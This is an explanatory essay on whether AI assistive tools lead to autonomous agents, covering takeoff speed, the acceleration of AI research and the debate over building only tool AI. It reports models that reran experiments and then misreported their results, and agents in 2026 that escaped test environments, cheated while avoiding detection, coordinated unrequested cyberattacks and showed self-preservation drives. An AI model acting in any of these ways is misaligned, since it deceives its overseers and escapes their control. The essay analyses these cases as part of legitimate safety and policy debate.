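Sales of assistive tools have paid part of the cost of developing agents. According to press reports, OpenAI expected revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024, mostly from ChatGPT subscriptions, and a loss of about $5 billion. Sales therefore covered a little over 40% of its costs, and investors covered the rest. Popular tools probably helped attract those investors, but these figures don't show how much of the money went into agents. Revenue from tools is not essential, however. Waymo built driverless taxis without selling driver assistance first, because Google's advertising business could pay for them.

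People who use agents reorganise their work. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users rely on "skills", which are reusable instructions for complex tasks, and that more than 10% run at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

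However, these people had already adopted an agent. The evidence for assistants points the other way, since the field experiment by Dillon and colleagues found little change in which tasks office workers did. Written instructions offer a closer link between assistance and autonomy. Agents can follow instructions that a team wrote for an assistant, and agent-first software projects that kept written instructions for AI tools saw a smaller rise in complexity. But clear instructions and well-defined tasks also make human review easier, which strengthens the case for keeping a reviewer.

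### Loss of skill

Assistance can weaken people's ability to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall.

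People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor most needs.

When reviewers lose skill, human review becomes less valuable, which strengthens the case for dropping it. Once reviewers miss enough errors, even the cheap, assisted check in the earlier reviewer calculation costs more than it saves. A company could reach that point even if its agent hadn't improved. Raisch and Krakowski add that companies that lose their experts also lose the ability to change an automated process, so automation becomes hard to reverse.

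### Chess: the team that stopped winning

In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which players consult a computer during the game. Computers were better at calculation and people at long-term planning. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), teams of people and computers outperformed both the best players and the best computers in open tournaments between 2005 and 2008, even though the programs were already stronger than any human.

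When players could use computers, the human skill that mattered soon changed from playing chess to choosing and tuning the programs. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players across different kinds of tournament up to 2017. In ordinary chess, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. When both sides could use computers, the players' ratings had almost no effect on the result. Skill with the programs did affect it, but that skill was unrelated to skill at chess, or even associated with weaker play.

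Players in correspondence chess have days to consider a move and may use computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning games a few years earlier by finding moves whose strength the programs had missed. Programs based on neural networks then corrected most of those weaknesses. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that in the next final, which ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws, and the other ten were wins only because one player had died.

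Chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough, so the many draws don't prove that the human players added nothing. But whatever they add no longer decides games. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, explain that a partner much weaker than the computer has few chances to improve its moves and many chances to make them worse. They think people can still contribute at a higher level, for example by setting goals or choosing tools.

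This change came from faster computers, better search and, later, programs learning from games against themselves, rather than from assisted play. AlphaZero, for example, was given only the rules and no human games, and it became stronger than any human. Chess therefore shows autonomy overtaking assistance, but it is weak evidence that assistance leads to autonomy.

### Airliners: the crew that stayed

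In the 1950s a long-distance airliner often carried five people on the flight deck: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. By the 1980s, better instruments and computers had let manufacturers design large airliners for two pilots. The number has not fallen since, although the autopilot typically does all but a few minutes of the flying.

Pilots have also lost some skills. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their manual control was rusty but mostly sound, while many had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors, and the crew stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people aboard. Regulators responded to such accidents by calling for more training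 and more manual flying rather than removing the pilots. Loss of skill therefore need not lead to autonomy if someone pays for the training to prevent it.

### Why chess and aviation differ

The two cases differ most in how easily anyone can show that the machine is good enough alone. A chess program can play thousands of games overnight, and its losses harm nobody. Airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, or roughly one in six million. To show with 95% confidence that flying with one pilot is no more dangerous, they would need about 18 million such flights without a fatal accident, nearly half of a year's traffic. American rules require two pilots, so airlines can't collect that evidence. In 2025 the European regulator published a study concluding that nobody could yet show that letting one pilot rest during the cruise is as safe as current practice.

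Flying is also less predictable than chess, where every position follows from the rules. A crew may face smoke, a sick passenger or a failure that the designers did not foresee. Removing pilots also saves little per passenger. If the second pilot costs $600 a flight and there are 150 passengers, the saving is $4 each. In a 2017 survey by the bank UBS, 54% of people said they would be unlikely to board a plane without a pilot.

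Most office work and programming lies between these cases. Companies can easily test agents on many tasks, as in chess, and few laws require a person to stay involved. But the work also involves surprises, and rare, serious errors are as hard to measure as they are in aviation.

### If customers were content with tools

Three of the six mechanisms would continue even if no customer wanted an agent. Developers would still collect data from assisted work and earn revenue from it, which they could spend on agents for their own research. People would also keep losing skills by using the tools, although employers could slow the loss with regular practice.

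The other three depend more on what customers choose to do. Trust leads to autonomy only if users act on it by handing over more work, and companies that don't intend to delegate have little reason to reorganise around it. Connections to files and software would remain in place and make a later switch to agents cheaper. Customers can forbid a developer to train on their data but can't control how it spends their subscription fees.

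## What the order of arrival implies for takeoff speed

How suddenly AI changes the economy depends partly on how far assistive tools have spread when autonomous agents arrive. If the tools are widely used by then, output should start rising well before the most powerful systems exist, and governments would have time to react. If most companies still aren't using them, more of the change could come at once.

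### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

"Slow takeoff" has more than one meaning. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for a transition lasting decades or centuries, and called a transition fast if it took minutes to days. In his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

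World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means growth of nearly 3% a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years, which takes growth of 19% a year, before it first doubles in one year. If annual growth rises to 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and then reaches 100%, output grows about 2.6-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling, so takeoff is slow. If growth is 3%, 3%, 5% and 10% and then jumps to 100%, output grows by only 23% in those four years, so takeoff is fast. A slow takeoff would still be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had. It would also affect people sooner than a fast one, because large changes would begin before the strongest systems arrived.

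Christiano expects a slow takeoff for three reasons:

1. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can build a somewhat weaker one that is nearly as useful.
2. People will deploy the weaker one.
3. Its profits will attract investment, so output and spending on AI will rise well before the strongest systems exist.

The usual objection to the first premise is based on human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains and similar in structure, yet only humans developed technology. If weaker AI is like a chimpanzee, it won't be worth much. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful.

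Sales since then support Christiano on this point. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But the world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so even $100 billion of revenue would be less than 0.1% of it. AI that falls well short of replacing people is clearly useful, but it has not yet produced growth close to 19%.

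### Regulation and slow institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, mainly disputes the second premise. He expects regulation and slow institutions to keep early AI out of most of the economy. An AI might design cheaper houses, for example, but builders would still need planning permission, and a drug designed by AI would still need years of trials.

Suppose such barriers keep AI out of sectors that account for 80% of spending. By Jones's rule of thumb for weak links, fully automating the other 20% would raise output by at most 25%, far short of a doubling. Output could then jump if a much stronger AI got past the barriers, either because governments removed them or because the AI could act without permission.

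Adoption so far fits part of Yudkowsky's prediction. Most American firms still weren't using AI in May 2026. But adoption was below average in retail, where few rules prevent it, so regulation can't be the only cause. Barriers also differ between countries, and a country that let AI into more of its economy would put pressure on the others. Christiano himself later put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30%.

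### Waiting for agents that fit themselves in

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives another reason to expect a jump. Companies must do a lot of tedious work to integrate early AI systems. Aschenbrenner expects later agents to need much less of it, because they could join a company like a new remote employee. If those agents arrive before companies finish integrating the earlier tools, much of the economic value will arrive with the agents.

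Suppose a company needs a year and $1 million to adopt a tool, which then saves $800,000 a year until agents replace it. If agents are four years away, the company gets three years of savings and gains $1.4 million. If they are two years away, it gets one year of savings and loses $200,000, so it would do better to wait for agents. Fast progress toward agents can therefore delay the adoption of tools, even if the tools work well.

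The calculation changes if some of the work is useful for agents too. If half of the $1 million is spent connecting files and software in ways that agents would also need, the company gains $300,000 by starting now, even if agents are only two years away. Many assistive tools need little integration work, and the share of people using AI at work is well above the share of firms that have adopted it. Aschenbrenner's argument applies best to tools that require a company to reorganise.

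Narayanan and Kapoor reply in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that slow adoption will limit agents as well. They compare AI with electricity, which took nearly 40 years after the first power stations to raise productivity much, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. An agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, but it can't give itself permission to use them, accept legal liability or persuade customers to trust it. If adopting a tool takes a year of technical work followed by a year of approvals and retraining, an agent that does the technical work in a week still leaves the year of approvals and retraining.

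There is evidence for both views. Waymo's driverless taxis had reached only 14 cities six years after opening to the public. But the number of people using Codex in legal departments grew about a hundredfold within months, from a very low base. Agents seem to spread quickly where employees can start using them without approval, and slowly where a regulator has to agree first.

### Jumps in capability, output and research speed

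These arguments are mainly about economic output. AI systems' abilities and the speed of research could also jump, and earlier assistance affects each of the three differently.

Assistive tools make growth in output smoother if companies adopt them before agents arrive. Suppose tools raise output from 100 to 130 over ten years, and agents then raise it to 200. In this case agents increase output by 54%, compared with 100% if nobody had used the tools.

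Assistive tools can smooth the growth of capability only indirectly, through investment. If developers had never spent more than $10 million on training a model, then discovered that a $10 billion model would pay for itself, they could increase spending a thousandfold within a few years, and capability might leap. Sales of chatbots and coding tools have instead helped developers raise spending in steps, which leaves less room for a sudden increase.

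Better algorithms could still cause a jump without more spending. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. McCandlish added that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

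Having assistive tools first offers the least protection against a rapid acceleration in AI research. AI developers can use a new model in their own work before they release it, with no regulator or cautious customer to slow them down. Early tools may make the acceleration start gradually, but they do not limit how steep it becomes. Research could therefore speed up a great deal while the rest of the economy looked normal, and AI could become hard to control before GDP changed much.

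### From partial to full automation of research

Tom Davidson, an AI forecasting researcher, modelled this feedback in "What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds" (2023). The model measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing used for training with the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, including research tasks, and this makes effective compute grow faster.

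*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises Davidson's prediction that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expects AI far beyond human ability within another year. His best guess is that doing every job requires about 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of them, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

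If effective compute grew tenfold every year, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years. If AI's help with research steadily raised the speed of progress until it was three times as fast by the end, the same increase would take about 2.2 years. The first tenfold step would take about ten months and the last about four. Capability would still pass through every level, but people would have less and less time to respond to each one.

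A simplified calculation shows why the last part of automation matters so much. Suppose every research task is necessary, AI does its share at no cost, and researchers move to whatever tasks remain.

| Share of research tasks that AI does | Speed of research, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

An assistive tool that doubled researchers' speed at every task would have the same effect as automating half of the tasks. To match 99% automation, it would have to make researchers a hundred times faster at everything. In reality, other constraints would limit the gain, above all the computing power needed for experiments.

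In "Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D" (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett estimate that research and development explains only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment and buildings. They also argue that researchers use such a wide range of skills that an AI able to replace them could replace most other workers too. On this view, automation would spread visibly through the economy before or alongside the automation of research.

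Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where most of the value lies, they could be wrong about the order. AI developers don't need to replace researchers completely to speed research up, and they have strong reasons to automate their own work first. AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments on computers, which suits agents better than, for example, laboratory work in biology does. But partial automation may have limited effects on the wider economy. In Sytsma's simulations, growth improved little when agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce.

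### How much AI has sped up AI research

Anthropic has adopted AI tools in the same order as other software companies. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then began to use agents that wrote whole files. By June 2026, their agents could run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

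Research output need not rise eightfold when the amount of code does. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that several standard economic models all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. The result also depends on what researchers do with the time they save. In the formula for stages of work, with σ at 0.25 and θ at 0.5, eight times as much code raises output by only 26% if effort at the later stage stays the same.

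METR has since measured the speed of progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

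*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. But other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

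If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power, and AI has sped up only the algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving algorithms requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the speed with the same computing power requires nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as research advances, so Cotra roughly estimates the current speedup at tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes.

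Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times, but people are bad at judging such speedups. If labour and experiments depended on each other more strongly than Cotra assumes, the labour speedup needed to explain the acceleration would be even larger, which might be reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. If the acceleration was 1.4 times instead of 2, the same calculation gives a labour speedup of only about 3.2 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

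METR's comparison also suggests that agents can add a lot to what assistive tools provide in AI research. Researchers already had chatbots, autocomplete and some early agents during its baseline period, and the acceleration came later, as agents took on longer work. But the models improved at the same time, and people still directed the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, although the company now has what it calls an automated research intern. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do. The company expects overall progress to speed up by less than such figures, because research has many bottlenecks.

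### What agents still can't do alone

Agents do much worse without people to direct them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the models' results with those of a recent method that human researchers had invented and neither model had seen.

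OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the better of the two models, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then gave misleading accounts of the results, so a person had to check everything. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still could not match it, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

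*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers and completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results. OpenAI reports more success with smaller tasks, saying its agents now finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

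These failures are compatible with a large speedup. In the simplified calculation, research goes ten times as fast when people do only 10% of the tasks, and it would stop if those people left. The tests therefore show that full automation has not arrived, but they provide little evidence of how fast research is already moving. They also cover very few projects, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier.

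Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year if the acceleration compounded. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. But even in Cotra's simple model, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up work on algorithms only tenfold if computing power for experiments stays the same. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks and how much it can learn from each experiment.

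### How much warning each pattern gives

If assistance spreads widely first, people will get most of their warning from ordinary economic life. Surveys will show more companies using AI, output per hour will rise, and workers will learn AI's typical mistakes while they are still checking its work. In Christiano's slow takeoff, governments would see years of growth far above any on record before output first doubled in a single year.

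If agents arrive before companies have gained much from assistive tools, economic statistics will give much less warning. Companies that wait for agents, as in Aschenbrenner's argument, show no gain until the agents arrive, so a government watching GDP might have only the months between the agents' release and their widespread use to respond. Slow adoption would give it more time, unless the danger came from agents inside an AI company.

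Programmers had time to learn how assistive tools fail before agents arrived, but in offices agents arrived before most firms had adopted AI at all. AI research seems to have sped up substantially, while growth in the world economy has so far hardly changed. The earliest warning of a takeoff is therefore more likely to come from AI companies than from economic data.

That warning can arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. If progress were twice as fast as before, that delay would cover nearly eight months of progress at the earlier rate.

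Forecasters were also surprised. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One reason may be that people watch for full automation. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

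Developers have begun to propose better early signals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested tracking pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree not to pass certain levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in reply, but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it could miss improvements in the skills that matter most for automating research.

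Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. AI's share of the research would show the move from assistance to autonomy most directly. If human researchers still did a tenth of the work, research could, by the simplified calculation, already be going ten times as fast. A government that waited for the human share to reach zero would therefore miss most of the warning.

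## The case for building only tools, premise by premise

Since warnings about autonomous agents may come late, some researchers propose not building the most powerful ones at all. AI would keep improving, but only as something that people use. The case for this policy rests on four premises:

1. Tools can deliver most of what people want from AI.
2. Most of the extreme risk comes from autonomous agents.
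3. Lawmakers and engineers can draw a line between tools and agents.
4. Governments and companies can hold that line.

The policy of building only tools needs all four premises. If nobody could enforce the limit on agents, for example, careful developers would give them up while careless ones built them anyway.

### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which was studying how to give a superintelligent AI safe goals. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his objection that the institute had neglected a simpler option, building AI as a tool. Google Maps is far better than a person at planning routes, but it only scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and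 reports the answer, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in almost any software.

Separating planning from acting lets a person reject a bad plan. *Tools versus agents* imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans: killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out either one, but anyone using a tool would reject the first.

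Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that this sounds safe only because it leaves out the difficult parts. A general planner can't examine every possible plan, so its suggestions depend on how it searches. Users may also be unable to check those suggestions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may not be able to tell whether the protein will even fold as predicted.

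Designers would also have to define what counts as a good explanation. If they reward explanations that make users happy, the AI may learn to please people rather than inform them. Chatbots have since shown this problem. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio attributes their flattery to training on human approval, because people often give higher ratings to what they want to hear.

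Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like Google Maps. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without human input, because consulting a person would be more trouble than it is worth.

### Services, limits on generality and a "Scientist AI"

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a large collection of AI services instead of a single superintelligent agent. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some would develop new services, so AI could improve quickly without any one system pursuing long-term goals. Drexler argues that customers would have little reason to want a general agent if services could do everything such an agent could. The 2026 market only partly fits this proposal. Companies sell many specialised AI products, but much of the work runs on a few general models that can also act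 as agents.

Aguirre's proposal restricts only AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, so it would allow a driverless taxi, which isn't general, and a highly intelligent general assistant that people direct. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, also campaigns for tool AI, but defines it as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. By that definition, a driverless taxi could be a tool.

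The most developed technical proposal is the Scientist AI, which Bengio and others described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and explain why, without pursuing any goal. Scientists could use it to speed up research, companies to check what agents propose to do, and AI researchers to design more advanced systems safely.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. Developers would first rewrite the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The AI would then have to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training would reward it only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone acts on its answers, so it would have no incentive to manipulate anyone. Separate code would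 take any actions the system needed and withhold answers that the AI rated too likely to cause harm.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous AI. The main idea is that serious harm would require many wrong answers that all err in the same direction. If a disaster required 20 particular errors, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. But errors may not be independent, since one flaw could make the AI underestimate many harms at once. The proof assumes that dangerous versions of the AI are rare to begin with and that training does not happen to favour them. It does not cover misuse or honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for rewriting the data but no finished method.

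Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build the Scientist AI. LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to Soltys (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA has also donated computing resources.

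LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so nobody yet knows whether a Scientist AI can match ordinary models. Its first use will be to block harmful actions by other companies' AI systems. If it succeeds, agents will become safer and more attractive to deploy, so the best-funded alternative to agents may end up helping people use them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that LawZero is already researching agentic extensions of its own system.

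### Gwern's two arguments for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect agents to beat tools. The economic reason is that an agent doesn't have to wait for people. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed.

The advantage of removing the person also grows as AI gets faster. If approval takes one minute and the AI's own work takes nine, dropping the approval saves 10% of the total time. If the AI's work takes six seconds, dropping it saves 91%. For a saving that large, a company might accept an agent that makes more mistakes than a person would. Gwern adds that customers want results, not advice. People who ask for directions would usually rather be at their destination. Regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption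 of agents, but Gwern expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

This argument is strongest where work is fast and errors do little harm. A minute's delay is disastrous in high-speed trading but hardly matters when designing a bridge.

Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. For example, an AI might have to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. Testing temperatures at random takes about 1,000 tests. An AI that chooses each temperature can start at 500 and halve the remaining range every time, so it needs only ten.

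The same applies to choices about computation and design. An AI can learn which parts of a problem to focus on, how long to work on it, which data to train on and even how to design its successor. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also points out that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

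Progress since 2016 supports Gwern's view of how to train AI. According to Bengio, today's most advanced models learn by trial and error to reason, use software and complete tasks. But a model that learns as an agent doesn't have to work as one. AlphaGo played against itself entirely inside a computer, and the finished program could have suggested moves to a human player. In the melting-point example, the AI could recommend each temperature and a person could run the ten tests.

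A tool falls behind when learning requires many quick experiments in the real world. At one minute per approval, a person would need about 167 hours to approve 10,000 of them. Gwern's second argument is a minor problem for a policy that restricts only how people use AI, but a serious one for the Scientist AI, which does not learn from the consequences of its actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* responds that a program can use the AI's probabilities to work out which experiment would be most informative, without trial-and-error training. Nobody has shown that this works as well as trial and error at scale.

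### Whether tools tend to become agents

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that the best plan a tool can propose will often be to use it as an agent. A good plan makes full use of the available resources, and the AI itself is one of them. If a company asks for the cheapest way to answer 10,000 emails a day, the best answer may be to let the AI send the replies. Armstrong adds that a complicated plan could turn the tool into an agent without its user noticing. One reader objected that an AI told to do a limited task and stop would have no reason to create an agent. Armstrong replied that the AI could suggest a plan that turned it into an agent and still stop afterward.

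The argument applies only if the tool searches widely and someone adopts its plan. But companies haven't needed an AI's advice to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that companies build them deliberately, because users want agents and investors are excited about them.

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that even a superintelligent AI need not pursue goals, though economic pressure will probably lead developers to build AI that does. One reason for that pressure is that an AI pursuing a goal can find solutions people would never have considered, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

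But Shah points out that the AI doesn't need to pursue a goal on its own, as long as the person and the AI together do. A person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan no further than that evening. Shah warns that a very powerful AI might be dangerous even if it plans only a day ahead.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* disagrees with Shah about how much pressure there is for AI to become goal-directed. An AI that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples could pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with, but less money. Avoiding this waste gives developers, or the AI itself, a reason to make its preferences consistent. This pressure makes goal-directed AI more likely, but not inevitable.

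### How much of the benefit tools can deliver

The benefits of a tool-only policy depend first on how far ahead one looks. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, assistance gives about half the GDP gain of automation by 2030. In Sytsma's simulations, however, tools provide only a few per cent of the gain by 2045.

The share of the benefit that comes from tools also depends on what counts as a tool. In the GitHub data, autocomplete alone provided a fifth of the gain in commits, while autocomplete and synchronous agents together provided four fifths. A policy that allowed synchronous agents would therefore keep much more of the benefit than one that allowed only autocomplete, but it would be harder to enforce, because users can leave many of these agents unattended by changing one setting.

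Some benefits depend little on autonomy. Imagine that developing a drug takes four years of research and eight years of trials. If a tool cut the research to one year and an agent cut it to six months, the tool would save 86% as much time as the agent. But a tool that only gives advice can't replace a self-driving car for someone who is unable to drive, however good the advice is.

### Dangerous agents and dangerous tools

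Bengio's explanation of incidents in 2026 supports the premise that agents are the main source of extreme risk. That year, agents escaped from test environments, cheated on tasks while trying to avoid detection, and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Bengio suggests that models pick up human drives such as self-preservation from the text they imitate. Trial-and-error training then rewards them for achieving goals, and almost any goal is easier to achieve if the model stays in operation and gains control. If this is right, such behaviour could become more severe as models improve. Bengio presents these ideas as hypotheses, but they fit the incidents better than the view that AI does only what users ask.

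But giving up agents would not prevent misuse. Be Giant notes that current AI can make cyberattacks easier and help someone trying to make a biological weapon. A person who follows a tool's instructions supplies the goal and takes the actions, so the tool doesn't need its own goals or the ability to act. Gwern cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that an AI that only answered questions, but answered them perfectly, could still give its owner enormous power.

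Keeping people involved may prevent some kinds of misuse. A dictator whose officials use AI tools still depends on their cooperation, which they can refuse, but a dictator with capable agents may not need officials. That protection is much weaker against a small group trying to release a virus, so a tool-only policy would still need controls on dangerous knowledge.

### Where the line could go

LawZero notes that all three ingredients of agency (intelligence, goals and available actions) are matters of degree. A law would therefore have to set a threshold, and each obvious place to set it has a weakness.

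| What the law restricts | Possible rule | How people could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No trial-and-error training on long tasks | Train on short tasks, then link them with a program |
| Actions | A person approves every action | Approve without reading |
| Time | No unattended work beyond a set number of hours | Run many short sessions in a row |
| Combined abilities | No AI with high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Dispute how high each one is |

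Karnofsky points out that programmers can separate planning from action, but a programmer who can change "carry out the plan" to "report the plan" can just as easily change it back. Many products already offer both modes, and the same model can answer questions in a chat window or work for hours as a coding agent.

A supervisor who has to approve every action may also have no time to think. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, the supervisor has 3.6 seconds for each one. And as Yudkowsky noted, ordinary software already acts without approval, so the rule would have to exempt it. Aguirre's combined test avoids that problem, because a car's fuel system, for example, is neither general nor very intelligent.

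Laws often set limits on things that vary by degree, such as a driver's speed or blood alcohol, and these limits work because police can measure both. Officials could measure how long an AI runs without human input much more easily than whether it is pursuing a goal, so a time limit may be the more practical rule, even though it is less closely related to the danger.

### What holding the line would take

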